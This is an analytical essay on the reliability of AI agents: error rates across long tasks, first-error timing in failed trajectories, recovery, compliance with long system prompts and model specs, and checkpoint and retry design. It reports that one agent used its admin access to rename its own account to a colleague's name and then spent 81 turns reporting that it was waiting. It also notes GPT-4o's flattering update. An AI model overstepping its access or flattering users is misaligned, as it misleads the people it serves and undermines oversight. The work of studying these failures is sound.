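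The pass rates, which count only complete successes, are also inconsistent with a constant hazard per human minute. DeepSeek V3 completed 92.9% of the shortest tasks. The longest tasks took people at least 24 times as long, so if the hazard were constant, the model would complete at most 17% of them, but it completed 79.8%.

Models also differ in which kinds of work they fail at most often. On tasks of 30 minutes or more, Llama 3.3 70B completed 12% of the software tasks and 68% of the web research tasks, while GLM-4.5 Air completed 77% and 50%. A team choosing between the two models would learn little from a time horizon averaged over both kinds of work.

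### Research tasks at OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures for real work by its own researchers rather than for benchmark tasks. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. Results varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

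These agents succeed on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so their 50% horizon seems to be a few hours at most, compared with about a working week on METR's suite. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, since a system may complete some tasks of several days and still fail at half of those that take an afternoon, as would happen with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

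Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. These ratios are rough because the METR horizons are extrapolated from a general index of model ability, but they are too large for the known uncertainties to explain. Errors in the human times might account for a factor of 2.3, and choosing a Weibull curve over a constant hazard changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

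The more likely cause is the type of work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a scoring program, and METR warns that most jobs have neither. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

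## What records of failed agent runs show

Success rates show how often agents fail at tasks of a given length. To test a step-by-step error model, researchers also need to know when the first error occurred, what the agent did next and whether it could still have recovered. They look for this in trajectories, the full records of what an agent wrote, did and saw during a run. Agents recover in roughly three in ten of the runs in which they make a mistake. Many failures begin with a mistaken belief or plan, which a list of steps does not include.

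### Three collections of runs

The 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied come from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Two of the systems, both built to answer research questions, account for 88 of the runs. Claude annotated the runs, reading each in full and filling in a 38-field form under a written protocol. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) each use a larger collection that includes successful runs, and in both, people make the final decision about where a run went wrong.

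| | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 95 | 1,184 | 1,367 |
| Successful runs | none | 610 | 1,151 |
| Work | Mostly research questions | Command-line tasks | Command-line tasks, software repair, biology data |
| Who located the error | A model | A model drafted, two people decided | Two people, with a third for disagreements |
| Error they marked | Earliest one that led to the failure | The one that decided the outcome | Earliest wrong step |

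Which error counts as the "first error" in a run can depend on the definition. *AgentRx* (2026) combines two of the definitions. Its annotators mark every failed step, then pick the earliest one from which the agent never recovers. The two larger collections also overlap, because Zhao's group took 71% of its runs from a public collection that Rahman's group also used. Any findings they share are therefore partly based on the same runs.

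### When the first error comes

In the question-answering runs, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and its visible symptom appeared after a further 67% of the run. The annotating model chose the same step as earlier human labels in 45% of runs and came within one step in 59%. Wang and colleagues do not report any check by human annotators using the paper's own protocol.

Zhao and colleagues recorded when each failed command-line run reached its decisive error, when the agent could no longer recover, and when the first sign of failure became visible. The medians were step 7, about step 12 and around step 16, and the median run lasted 27 steps. Comparing these medians overstates how long agents usually had to recover, because within individual runs the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and in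 20% it was more than ten steps.

In Rahman and colleagues' command-line runs, the first mistake also came at a median of step 7. In software repair the median was step 14, and the median failed run had only 23 steps. The later start could be because their annotators counted only decisions that change something, and a coding agent may read many files before its first edit. These positions may not be exact, because the released benchmark lists 600 software runs, while the corpus it supposedly comes from has only 565.

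An early first error doesn't mean that early steps are riskier. Suppose an agent makes errors at a constant rate, averaging λ per run. Among runs with at least one error, the chance that the first has come by a fraction *x* of the run is

$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda x}}{1-e^{-\lambda}}$$

When λ is 3.7, this reaches one half at *x* = 0.18, so a constant rate could produce the median that Wang's group found. Failed runs also tend to run long, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run's total length.

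### Errors gather in a minority of runs

Rahman's group labeled every step of 2,416 software and command-line runs, including the successful ones. Their counts allow a direct test of the product rule on agents. The forecasts below are for a run of average length, about 30 steps.

| | Software repair | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Steps labelled wrong | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Forecast of error-free runs from that rate | 26% | 3% |
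| Steps labelled wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Forecast of error-free runs from that rate | 40% | 18% |
| Measured error-free runs | 54% | 55% |

Multiplying the average success rates of the steps gives far too low an estimate of the share of clean runs, as expected under THERP's assumption of positive dependence. Some of the shortfall comes from mistakes that follow other mistakes, and the second forecast leaves out most of these. The rest probably comes from differences between runs, since the data combine easy and hard tasks and several models. Run length also explains part of the shortfall, because it varies and short runs are more likely to be clean.

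After a wrong step, the next step was also wrong 40% of the time in software repair and 58% on the command line. In the dependence formula, these rates give *c* values of 0.37 and 0.53. THERP's high level of dependence is 0.5, and Lee's estimate for unusual tool calls is 0.23. Lee compared calls within the same run, whereas the new figures pool all runs, so part of the apparent dependence arises because some runs go badly throughout.

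### The agent that renamed its own account

Wang and colleagues' main example, a trajectory that isn't among the 95, shows how well an event tree can describe a real failure. The agent, running on Amazon Nova Pro, worked in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server.

The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It opened the user administration page and changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner". It then guessed two web addresses and ran two searches, without success. It opened a chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and sent him a message that began "Hi Alex". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex to reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), the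 benchmark that supplied the task, describes the agent as renaming another user, but the released record shows that it renamed its own account.

A THERP analyst might divide the task like this:

- A: open a chat with Alex Turner.
- B: ask where the repository is.
- C: if no reply comes, check the recipient or try another route.
- D: copy the repository.
- E: start the server.

If capital letters mark failures, the run follows the path AbC, and steps D and E never happen. Much of this is familiar. Picking the wrong name from a list (A) is an ordinary slip, C is a missed recovery, and D and E are omissions.

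The 81 waiting turns are harder to represent. If the agent had a 90% chance of overlooking the problem on each turn, independently, it would miss it on all 81 in about one of every 5,000 runs. Even under THERP's high dependence, that would happen in only 1.5% of runs. The turns behaved like one chance to recover rather than 81, because the agent kept the same belief throughout.

The tree has no branch for the renaming, just as a tree for Three Mile Island would have had none for shutting off the emergency supply. It also would not count most of what followed the renaming as error. The agent believed it had asked Alex a question, and waiting is sensible after asking a colleague something. About 83% of its 98 actions were therefore useless, though reasonable given that belief.

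### Correct steps in a wrong plan

Other runs fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues describe one in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without printing anything. The agent assumed the command had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It discovered this only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. In ten of the runs that Wang's group studied, a managing agent passed its team a garbled question or a different one, so the team answered the wrong question however well it worked.

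Acting on an unverified assumption was the most common cause of decisive errors in Zhao's collection, at 31%, ahead of missing knowledge at 24%. In Rahman and colleagues' data, reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Invalid or badly formed actions were more common overall, and many resulted from an earlier error. Language models assigned these categories, though two of the models agreed reasonably well on the broad groups.

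A step model can make room for plans by giving the plan its own probability. If the plan is right with probability π, and each of *n* steps then succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of success is

$$\pi\,p^{\,n}$$

With π at 80% and *p* at 99.9%, the agent completes 72% of 100-step tasks, and better execution can never raise that above 80%. Extrapolating from the 72% with the pure product rule gives 52% success at 200 steps, while the formula that includes π gives 65%. Mistaken plans are therefore another possible reason why measured success falls more slowly with length than a constant hazard predicts.

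SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA already separate failures to understand a situation from failures to act on it. To apply either method to an agent, someone would still have to measure how often the agent's plans are wrong, and those plans change during a run.

The annotators found no decisive mistake in 43% of Rahman's failed runs, which is a bigger problem for step models. Of all the runs in which they marked no step as wrong, 42% failed, but in an event tree, a run that succeeds at every fork must succeed. Rahman's group thinks these failures built up gradually through several weak decisions. The annotators may also have missed some mistakes, and they used a narrow definition of error, in which a step had to lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

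### How often agents recover

In 34 of Wang and colleagues' 95 runs, the agent responded to the error, usually by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses completely removed the faulty state, and four removed part of it. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

This zero is very weak evidence of how often agents recover. The sample leaves out successful runs, and the protocol identifies only the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error the agent fully repaired. In 11 of these runs, the earlier human labels marked a step before the one the model chose, and most of those steps were real mistakes that the agents later corrected.

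The lack of successful runs also limits the finding that most failed runs contained contrary evidence. Agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of the 68 runs that contained it, acknowledged it but carried on in 19, and acted on it in seven. Agents in successful runs may act on such evidence far more often.

Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of their successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Counting the failed runs too, about 27% of runs containing an error succeeded. Rahman's figure for runs with a marked first mistake is 30.5%, but the two collections overlap, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Only about 10% of all Zhao's runs were free of errors, but 34% succeeded. A forecast that assumed no recovery would therefore have been too low by a factor of more than three, even with perfectly measured error rates.

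Recovery varied widely with the kind of work. In Rahman and colleagues' data, agents solved the task after a first mistake 72% of the time in software repair and 19% on the command line. They attribute the gap to tests, which show a coding agent when something is wrong and whether a fix worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, and Rahman's group calls the recovery results directional.

Noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software repair they recovered 76% of the time either way, and on the command line they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Zhao's group seems to have found the opposite, with 92% of successful runs responding to a warning sign before it was too late, compared with 37% of failed runs. Timing may explain much of that gap, because the first visible sign in failed runs usually came after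 the point of no return, too late for any response to count.

Observational data cannot show whether an agent recovered because it is good at recovering or because its error was easy to fix. Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026), in *SecondChance*, dealt with this by giving different models the same errors. They saved 129 states just after an agent had made a mistake, then had 12 models continue from them, with up to four levels of help. GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help, 15% when told that an error had occurred, 16% when told where it was, and 27% with guidance on the repair. Across all models, knowing the location of the error barely helped.

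These rates are lower than those in the other collections partly because the test is stricter. Full recovery required finishing the task and, in conversations with a user, disclosing the error. Many of the errors produced no warning, and only 57 of the 129 had a known fix. On the fixable errors it faced, GPT-6.1-sol recovered 54% of the time with guidance. Success rates also don't reflect all the damage. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 passing runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment.

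Detection can still be the main obstacle in other settings. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) tested an agent that managed computing capacity as demand changed. The agent's own checks missed 37 of 46 failures that it then repaired when called on to do so.

### Would going back have helped?

The annotating model also classified 35 of the 95 runs as recoverable by restoring the agent's own state to just before the error. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would presumably repeat it. In the remaining four, the error had already corrupted state that the agents shared.

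Nobody reran the agents to check, and 35 could be too low because a model restarted from the same point may choose a different plan. In the Toolathlon data that Lee analysed, the same model both passed and failed the same task in 23% of cases. But restoring a run helps only if someone knows it has gone wrong. When the annotator listed the controls that could have detected the error and intervened, checkpointing qualified in one run. A separate judge that read the ignored evidence qualified in 74% of runs, but that is also an untested opinion about what would have happened.

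Restoring the agent's memory to a point before it renamed its account would not have repaired the simulated company either, because the account would still have had the wrong name.

### Crashes recorded as agent errors

The surrounding software partly or wholly caused some of the failures in these records. Wang and colleagues read runs of Magentic-One, one of the two main systems in the sample, and repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had rejected a request from the agent in charge. The run then stopped, and the harness printed a final answer that no agent had written. A text search of the benchmark's 58 Magentic-One runs found this crash in 26, of which 25 ended with such an answer. The benchmark's human annotators blamed the agent in charge for four of those 25 failures and other agents, mostly the one that browses the web, for the other 21.

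The blamed agents may well have made real mistakes before the crash. But the crash removed any chance to correct them, so these runs cannot show whether the agents would have recovered. A researcher who used the labels to estimate each agent's error rate would count some of the provider's failures as the web browser's errors.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this by excluding the 1,197 of 5,040 runs in their full design that crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to finish. They then kept only the 89 of 240 tasks that offered a fair comparison between systems. Excluding unfinished runs keeps crashes from counting against the agents, but it may also discard runs in which an agent repeated itself until time ran out. Their recovery rate therefore applies only to runs that finished, and the rate for all runs could be lower.

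## Long system prompts and behavioural specifications

After a failure like the renamed account, an operator can add a rule against it to the system prompt. Prompts that grow this way can reach hundreds of clauses, and so can behavioural specifications, the documents in which developers describe how they want their models to behave. Most clauses don't apply to most replies, so multiplying hundreds of pass rates gives too low an estimate of reliability.

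### Counting the clauses that apply

Suppose a system prompt has 200 clauses and a model follows each one 99.5% of the time, independently of the others. If all 200 apply to every reply, 37% of replies comply fully, compared with 94% if only 12 apply. The number of applicable clauses therefore matters far more than the length of the document, unless the clauses that don't apply also reduce compliance.

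They can do so in two ways. The first is that the model may act on a clause where it doesn't belong, for example by demanding an order number from a customer who only wants to know the opening hours. Let $q_i$ be the chance of breaking clause *i* when it applies, and $f_i$ the chance of wrongly acting on it when it doesn't. Then

$$P(\text{full compliance}) = \prod_{i\ \text{applies}} (1-q_i)\ \times \prod_{i\ \text{does not}} (1-f_i)$$

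If the model misapplies each of the other 188 clauses just 0.1% of the time, full compliance falls from 94% to 78%.

A longer list may also make the relevant clauses harder to follow. On Kutomanov's fitted curve for GPT-4o mini, going from 12 rules to 200 would multiply the odds of an error by 5.7. A model that follows each of 12 clauses 99.5% of the time in a short prompt would then follow each 97.2% of the time in the long one, and the share of replies that follow all 12 would fall from 94% to 71%. This estimate is rough at best, because it applies results for word replacements in one small model to ordinary rules and extrapolates from lists of at most 128 rules.

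The risk of a violation also grows over a conversation. If 12 clauses apply to each reply and the model follows each clause 99.5% of the time, only 30% of 20-reply conversations would contain no violation.

An evaluator has to decide which rules apply before counting violations. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) instructs its judge model to ignore any rule that is irrelevant to the user's question. A rule also doesn't apply when it conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) gives each rule one of five authority levels, from "root", which neither operators nor users can override, down to "guideline", which context alone can override. An evaluator who ignored these levels would penalize a model for correctly following the higher-ranking instruction.

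### Instructions from working agents

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the system prompts of 50 real agents, including the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. Annotators wrote user requests to go with these prompts, starting from GPT-4o drafts. The 707 resulting instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. Programs, GPT-4o or a combination of the two checked each constraint, and a conditional constraint counted only if its condition held.

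The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The best per-constraint pass rate was 59.8%, from o1-mini, and the best all-pass rate was 27.2%, from QwQ-32B. With an average of 11.9 constraints, the product rule would give o1-mini an all-pass rate of 0.2%. Its actual rate was 26.9%, which the rule would give for between two and three constraints. Unmet conditions remove some constraints from the count, some prompts have far fewer constraints than average, and failures may cluster in particular responses. These could explain the gap, but the published scores don't separate their effects.

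Models had particular trouble with conditional constraints. o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of plainly stated constraints but only 37.5% of conditional ones, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*". Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed, deleted the conditions so that the constraints always applied, and ran the prompts again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that in those cases the model could follow the rule but had misjudged whether it applied. If conditions narrow a 200-clause document to 12 applicable clauses, a model that misjudges them loses part of that benefit.

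Hardly any response met every constraint when the instruction was longer than 6,000 words. Qi and colleagues conclude that operators should avoid such prompts. But the longest instructions and the shorter ones come from different agents and contain different constraints, so comparing them doesn't show how much length contributed to the failures.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers somewhat newer models and tests system prompts separately. Experts wrote 1,645 conversations and a list of criteria for each. The instructions come from a single complex request, earlier turns of the conversation, or the system prompt. A judge model, o3-mini, checked the final response against each criterion. The table gives the all-pass rates and, in brackets, the per-criterion pass rates that would produce them if failures were independent and every conversation had the average number of criteria.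 All the models except GPT-4.1 reasoned before answering.

| Model | Single request (7.4 criteria) | Earlier turns (6.1 criteria) | System prompt (9.8 criteria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9% (98.1%) | 73.9% (95.1%) | 72.8% (96.8%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% (97.6%) | 73.3% (95.0%) | 67.3% (96.0%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.1% (95.7%) | 57.1% (91.2%) | 59.4% (94.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9% (96.4%) | 61.8% (92.4%) | 53.8% (93.9%) |

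Three of the four models have their lowest all-pass rate on system prompts. But for all four, the implied pass rate per criterion is higher on system prompts than on instructions from earlier turns. The system-prompt conversations look hardest mainly because they have more criteria.

These scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use, because the experts kept only prompts on which a model had already failed. Errors by the judge lower them too. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of criteria, a perfect set of responses to the system-prompt conversations would score about 91%.

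### From 10 rules to 160

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, all of which applied. Five rules were the same in every prompt: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Programs checked every rule, and each figure below comes from 160 essays. The last column is the ten-rule rate raised to the eighth power.

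| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Forecast for 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 27% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 8% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 1% |

The forecast is much too high for the three strongest models. If anything, it should have been too low, because the five fixed rules are harder than the word rules and make up half of a ten-rule prompt but only a sixteenth of an 80-rule one. Eliav also reports the collapse by 80 rules when scoring only the five fixed rules. Claude Sonnet 5 met all five in at least 93.8% of essays with ten rules, so the added rules must have made the original ones harder to follow. One possible reason is that dozens of required words are hard to fit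 within the word-count range.

A model can follow most of its instructions and still have an observed all-pass rate of zero. If it follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, it could follow all 80 in only about 2% of essays, and a true rate of 2% is consistent with no successes in 160 essays.

Whether Eliav wrote the rules as a bulleted list, plain lines, prose or a table made little difference to most models. The exception was Gemini, whose per-rule pass rate with 40 rules was 18 points lower for prose than for plain lines. Many of the affected responses contained leftover rule-checking notes instead of an essay. Placement mattered somewhat more. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Haiku's per-rule pass rate by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7, and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5. An operator therefore cannot assume that a layout that works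 for one model will suit another.

### Rules in company policies

Most business rules restrict what an agent may do rather than how it writes. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark, has an agent serve a simulated customer of a shop or an airline under a written policy, then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at the same task was below 25%. Comparing databases reveals a forbidden refund, but it doesn't show whether the agent forgot the rule or misjudged whether it applied.

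*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) has a design that can separate some of these causes. Each scenario comes in three versions:

- The rule appears only in one section of an internal document that the task mentions. A finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment, for example, while the payment tool shows that one is missing.
- The user states the same rule in the request, along with the items it covers.
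- No rule exists and the circumstances permit the action.

Comparing the first two versions shows how many violations occur because the agent has to find the rule and work out that it applies. The third version measures excessive caution, which corresponds to $f_i$ in the formula above. Without this control, an agent that refused every payment would score well.

### Clauses learned in training

A developer can put a clause in the prompt or train the model to follow it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited trained behaviour by testing models on specifications published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without putting the text in the prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote test prompts for each statement in the specifications. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, chosen to produce a range of compliant and non-compliant responses, and models judged the responses.

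The main test was whether each developer's models satisfied its own document according to its own judge. Anthropic scored 81.6%, OpenAI 75.9% and Google 64%. Because of how the prompts were chosen, these scores don't show how often the models violate their documents in everyday use. Google's score is especially hard to interpret because the audit applied rules written for Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, to Gemini. Each prompt targeted one statement, and an ordinary request would involve only a few of the 46 in OpenAI's document, so it would also be wrong to raise OpenAI's 75.9% to the power of 46.

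A high score also doesn't show that a model learned its behaviour from the document. Anthropic's models complied with OpenAI's specification more often overall than OpenAI's own models did, presumably because many of its statements describe what any well-behaved assistant would do. A partly arbitrary requirement is a better test. For example, OpenAI specified refusals of about one sentence, and GPT models generally complied, while models from other developers tended to write longer refusals with more commentary.

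Some low scores reflect the wording of the specification. One statement required the assistant to help prevent imminent harm, but also to give only a disclaimer and generic advice. Judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues consider those responses true to the statement's purpose and blame its wording.

Results from experiments on prompts may not carry over to trained clauses. When a model reads 200 rules in a prompt, they all share its attention while it writes. A trained clause takes up no room in the prompt, so doubling the length of the specification need not have the effect that Kutomanov measured. It could cause a different problem if training on one clause weakens compliance with another. None of these studies tested this, but a developer could do so by training copies of one model on specifications of different lengths and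 measuring compliance with the clauses that the specifications share.

Failures of the two kinds of clause also spread differently. An operator can edit a prompt within minutes and the change affects one product, whereas an error in training affects every product that uses the model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users more, contrary to OpenAI's specification. OpenAI attributed this to how it had weighted different kinds of feedback. The faulty simulator training before the Robinson fire was a similar shared cause of failures.

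Training can also make a model better at following prompts in general. He et al. rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for meeting lists of written criteria, which raised its score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points.

### OpenAI's five values

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that its models are taking more consequential actions and will meet situations their instructions don't address. They therefore need to understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement, while remaining under human oversight.

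The new version still contains many rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance on using context and an updated chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the two versions and finds the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't fully reflect the new version. OpenAI is looking for training methods to help them learn its principles, according to the same summary.

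Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI removed mostly guidance on style. The version described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had a section on formatting and delivery. Style clauses apply to almost every reply, so removing them raises the share of fully compliant replies more than removing the same number of clauses about rare dangers. If a model follows each clause 99.5% of the time, cutting the number of always-applicable clauses from 12 to eight lowers the share of replies with a violation from 5.8% to 3.9%. OpenAI doesn't give this as a reason for the removals. Mowshowitz objects that some of the removed guidance wasn't about style, since the old version told models to love humanity and be curious.

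Supporters of principles argue that no list of rules can anticipate every case, so a model that only follows rules will sometimes have no guidance, just as an event tree has no branch for an operator's unexpected but sensible action. The CPR example shows that a rule can also give the wrong answer in a case it does cover. Mowshowitz takes the argument further in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* and predicts that alignment based purely on rules will fail once models are capable enough. Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more weight on character and virtue, and Mowshowitz thinks the October update widened the contrast.

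The main argument for explicit rules is that people can check them. Anyone can count the sentences in a refusal, but two careful judges may disagree about whether a reply showed care. Developers who replace rules with principles lose much of their ability to forecast failures, because without an agreed verifier they have no pass rates to multiply. Explicit rules also let the public know what to expect, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for a clear public framework that people can understand and help shape. A further argument is that a model acting on its own judgement may override the people it serves. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Spec that warns of a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Under the Spec, the model should raise consequences the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision to the user.

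A model may follow a short list of principles no more reliably than a longer list of rules. If all five values bear on every reply and the model follows each one 99% of the time, 95% of replies will comply with all five, about the same as with 12 rules that it follows 99.5% of the time each. The failures are also likely to be less independent, because a model that misunderstands "care" will make the same mistake wherever that value is relevant. Training examples could reduce these misunderstandings, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with hard cases.

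Rules work better for requirements that come up often and that a program or a careful reader can verify, while judgement has to cover situations that have no rule. The Spec already combines the two, but no published experiment seems to compare the same model trained on a rule-based document and on a judgement-based one.

### Rewriting, repeating and ranking instructions

Operators usually cannot retrain a model, but they can edit the prompt. Anand and Chattaraj tested a single rewrite, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned a random list of 8 to 20 instructions into a numbered checklist. The model grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped, noted which should take priority in a conflict, and ended the checklist with a reminder to verify every item. An operator can run this rewrite once and reuse the result for every later request.

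On average across list lengths, the rewrite raised GPT-5-mini's per-constraint pass rate by 11.0 points (95% interval 7.9 to 14.5) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The next table gives the results for 20 instructions, including two controls.

| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 20.4% | 45.3% | 62.7% |
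| Rewritten | 32.2% | 50.3% | 56.0% |
| Original with extra text | 21.2% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Reordered by type only | 21.4% | 46.3% | 50.1% |

The controls rule out the longer prompt and the new order as the source of GPT-5-mini's gain, but the trial can't separate the effects of merging, the priority notes and the checklist, because the rewrite always included all three. Sorting the instructions by type lowered Sonnet's score by more than 12 points, so tidying a prompt for its own sake can do harm. In a smaller test of nine models with 20 instructions each, scores for the largest model from each of three developers changed by between −2 and +4 points. GPT-5-mini benefited most, but it still missed two-thirds of its instructions after the rewrite.

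Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt has produced gains ranging from almost nothing to 22 points. The largest gain came from conversations in which users had scattered up to six requirements over as many as 20 turns, so the repetition also gathered them in one place. A system prompt already has its rules in one place, so repeating them should help less. GPT-4o mini did worst on the last of Kutomanov's rules, even though they were nearest to the text it had to change, so putting rules close to the task isn't enough by itself. According to Kutomanov's review, Zeng and colleagues found that several models did better when the hardest constraints came first.

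Asking for a plan doesn't seem to help either. In Vasileva's tests, models that planned before writing could handle no more constraints than before.

Stating priorities helps only if the model applies them correctly. About a quarter of the instructions in AGENTIF contain rules about other rules, and models did worst on those that required them to follow one particular constraint out of several. When two rules contradict each other, a priority note only determines which one applies, so the evaluator has to stop counting the other. An operator who finds the contradiction before deployment can get the same result without relying on the model by deleting one of the rules.

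Removing duplicate rules is safe but improves reliability less than one would expect from the number of clauses removed. *ZORO* (2026) is a tool for managing the rules in AGENTS.md, a file where software teams leave instructions for coding agents. In one example, a user merges "Buttons should be imported from the design system" with "Avoid importing buttons from external libraries". An agent that breaks one of these rules nearly always breaks the other, so merging them shortens the list without removing an independent chance to fail.

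### Loading clauses only when they are relevant

An operator can also keep most clauses out of the prompt and have software add the ones each request needs. In the earlier example, extending a prompt from 12 relevant clauses to 200 reduced full compliance from 94% to 71%. Loading only the 12 relevant clauses would restore compliance to 94%, as long as the software never missed one.

If the selector misses each relevant clause with probability *m*, and the model always breaks a clause that it cannot see, full compliance becomes

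$$[(1-m)\times 0.995]^{12}$$

This is 83% when *m* is 1% and 74% when it is 2%. Above 2.3%, the operator would do better to load all 200 clauses. If the extra clauses do no harm, selection can only make results worse. The assumption is pessimistic for clauses such as "be polite", which a model mostly follows without being told, but realistic for a refund limit that the model can get only from the clause.

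Selection also means that the selector, rather than the model, has to judge whether a clause's condition is met. A program can do this reliably when the condition is a fact in a database, such as the customer's country. When the condition depends on what the customer means, the selector will probably be another language model, which will make errors of its own. An operator can reduce the risk by always loading the clauses whose violation would do the most harm and selecting only among the rest.

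### Moving rules into code

Some clauses can be left out of the prompt and enforced by automatic checks instead. *Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a system in which models write code for explainer videos. When a model makes a mistake that a program can recognise, the system stores a small check for it, along with examples that must fail the check and examples that must pass. One check catches animations that show an element before its cue. The checks run on every finished video, whichever model wrote it, but they can detect only mistakes that are visible in the video's code.

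If code enforces six of the 12 applicable clauses perfectly, the model has only six left to follow, and full compliance rises from 94% to 97%. The benefit is greater for clauses that models often break, such as exact word or paragraph counts, which are also among the easiest for a program to check.

Code can also make a decision entirely by itself. In an example from *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), an applicant asks whether she has a place on a master's programme. The language model turns the question into three fields: the type of request, the programme and the applicant. The code rejects any value not on its list, looks up the applicant's record and applies the admission rules. The model then phrases the decision in a friendly sentence that must contain the decision word.

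The model never receives the admission rules, so it cannot omit or misapply them, however many there are. It can still misread the question. If Nora asks about one programme and the model fills in the other, the program will accept the value because both are on the list, and will give a correct answer about the wrong programme.

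## Checks, retries and checkpoints in agent design

Moving rules into code removes some chances to fail, but a long task still leaves many steps to the model. A designer can check the work at intervals, return to a saved state when a check fails, and try again. How much this helps depends on how often the check detects a fault and on whether the second attempt tends to repeat the first one's errors. In most of the evidence so far, retries and checks help less than they would if errors were independent.

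### A hundred steps and ten checks

Suppose an agent must complete 100 steps and has an independent 1% chance of error on each. It finishes without error 37% of the time (0.99^100). Now suppose a check follows each block of ten steps, catching 90% of faulty blocks and never rejecting a good one. When the check finds a fault, the agent returns to the state saved before that block and repeats the ten steps, as often as necessary.

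A block of ten steps is correct with probability *p* = 0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%. Let *d* be the detection rate, here 90%. Each attempt ends in one of three ways:

- The block is correct and passes, with probability *p*.
- The block is faulty and passes anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), or about 1%.
- The check catches a fault and the block starts again.

The third outcome only delays the choice between the other two, so the chance that an accepted block is correct is

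$$r = \frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-d)} = \frac{0.9044}{0.9044+0.0096} = 98.95\%$$

All ten blocks are correct 0.9895¹⁰ of the time, or 90%.

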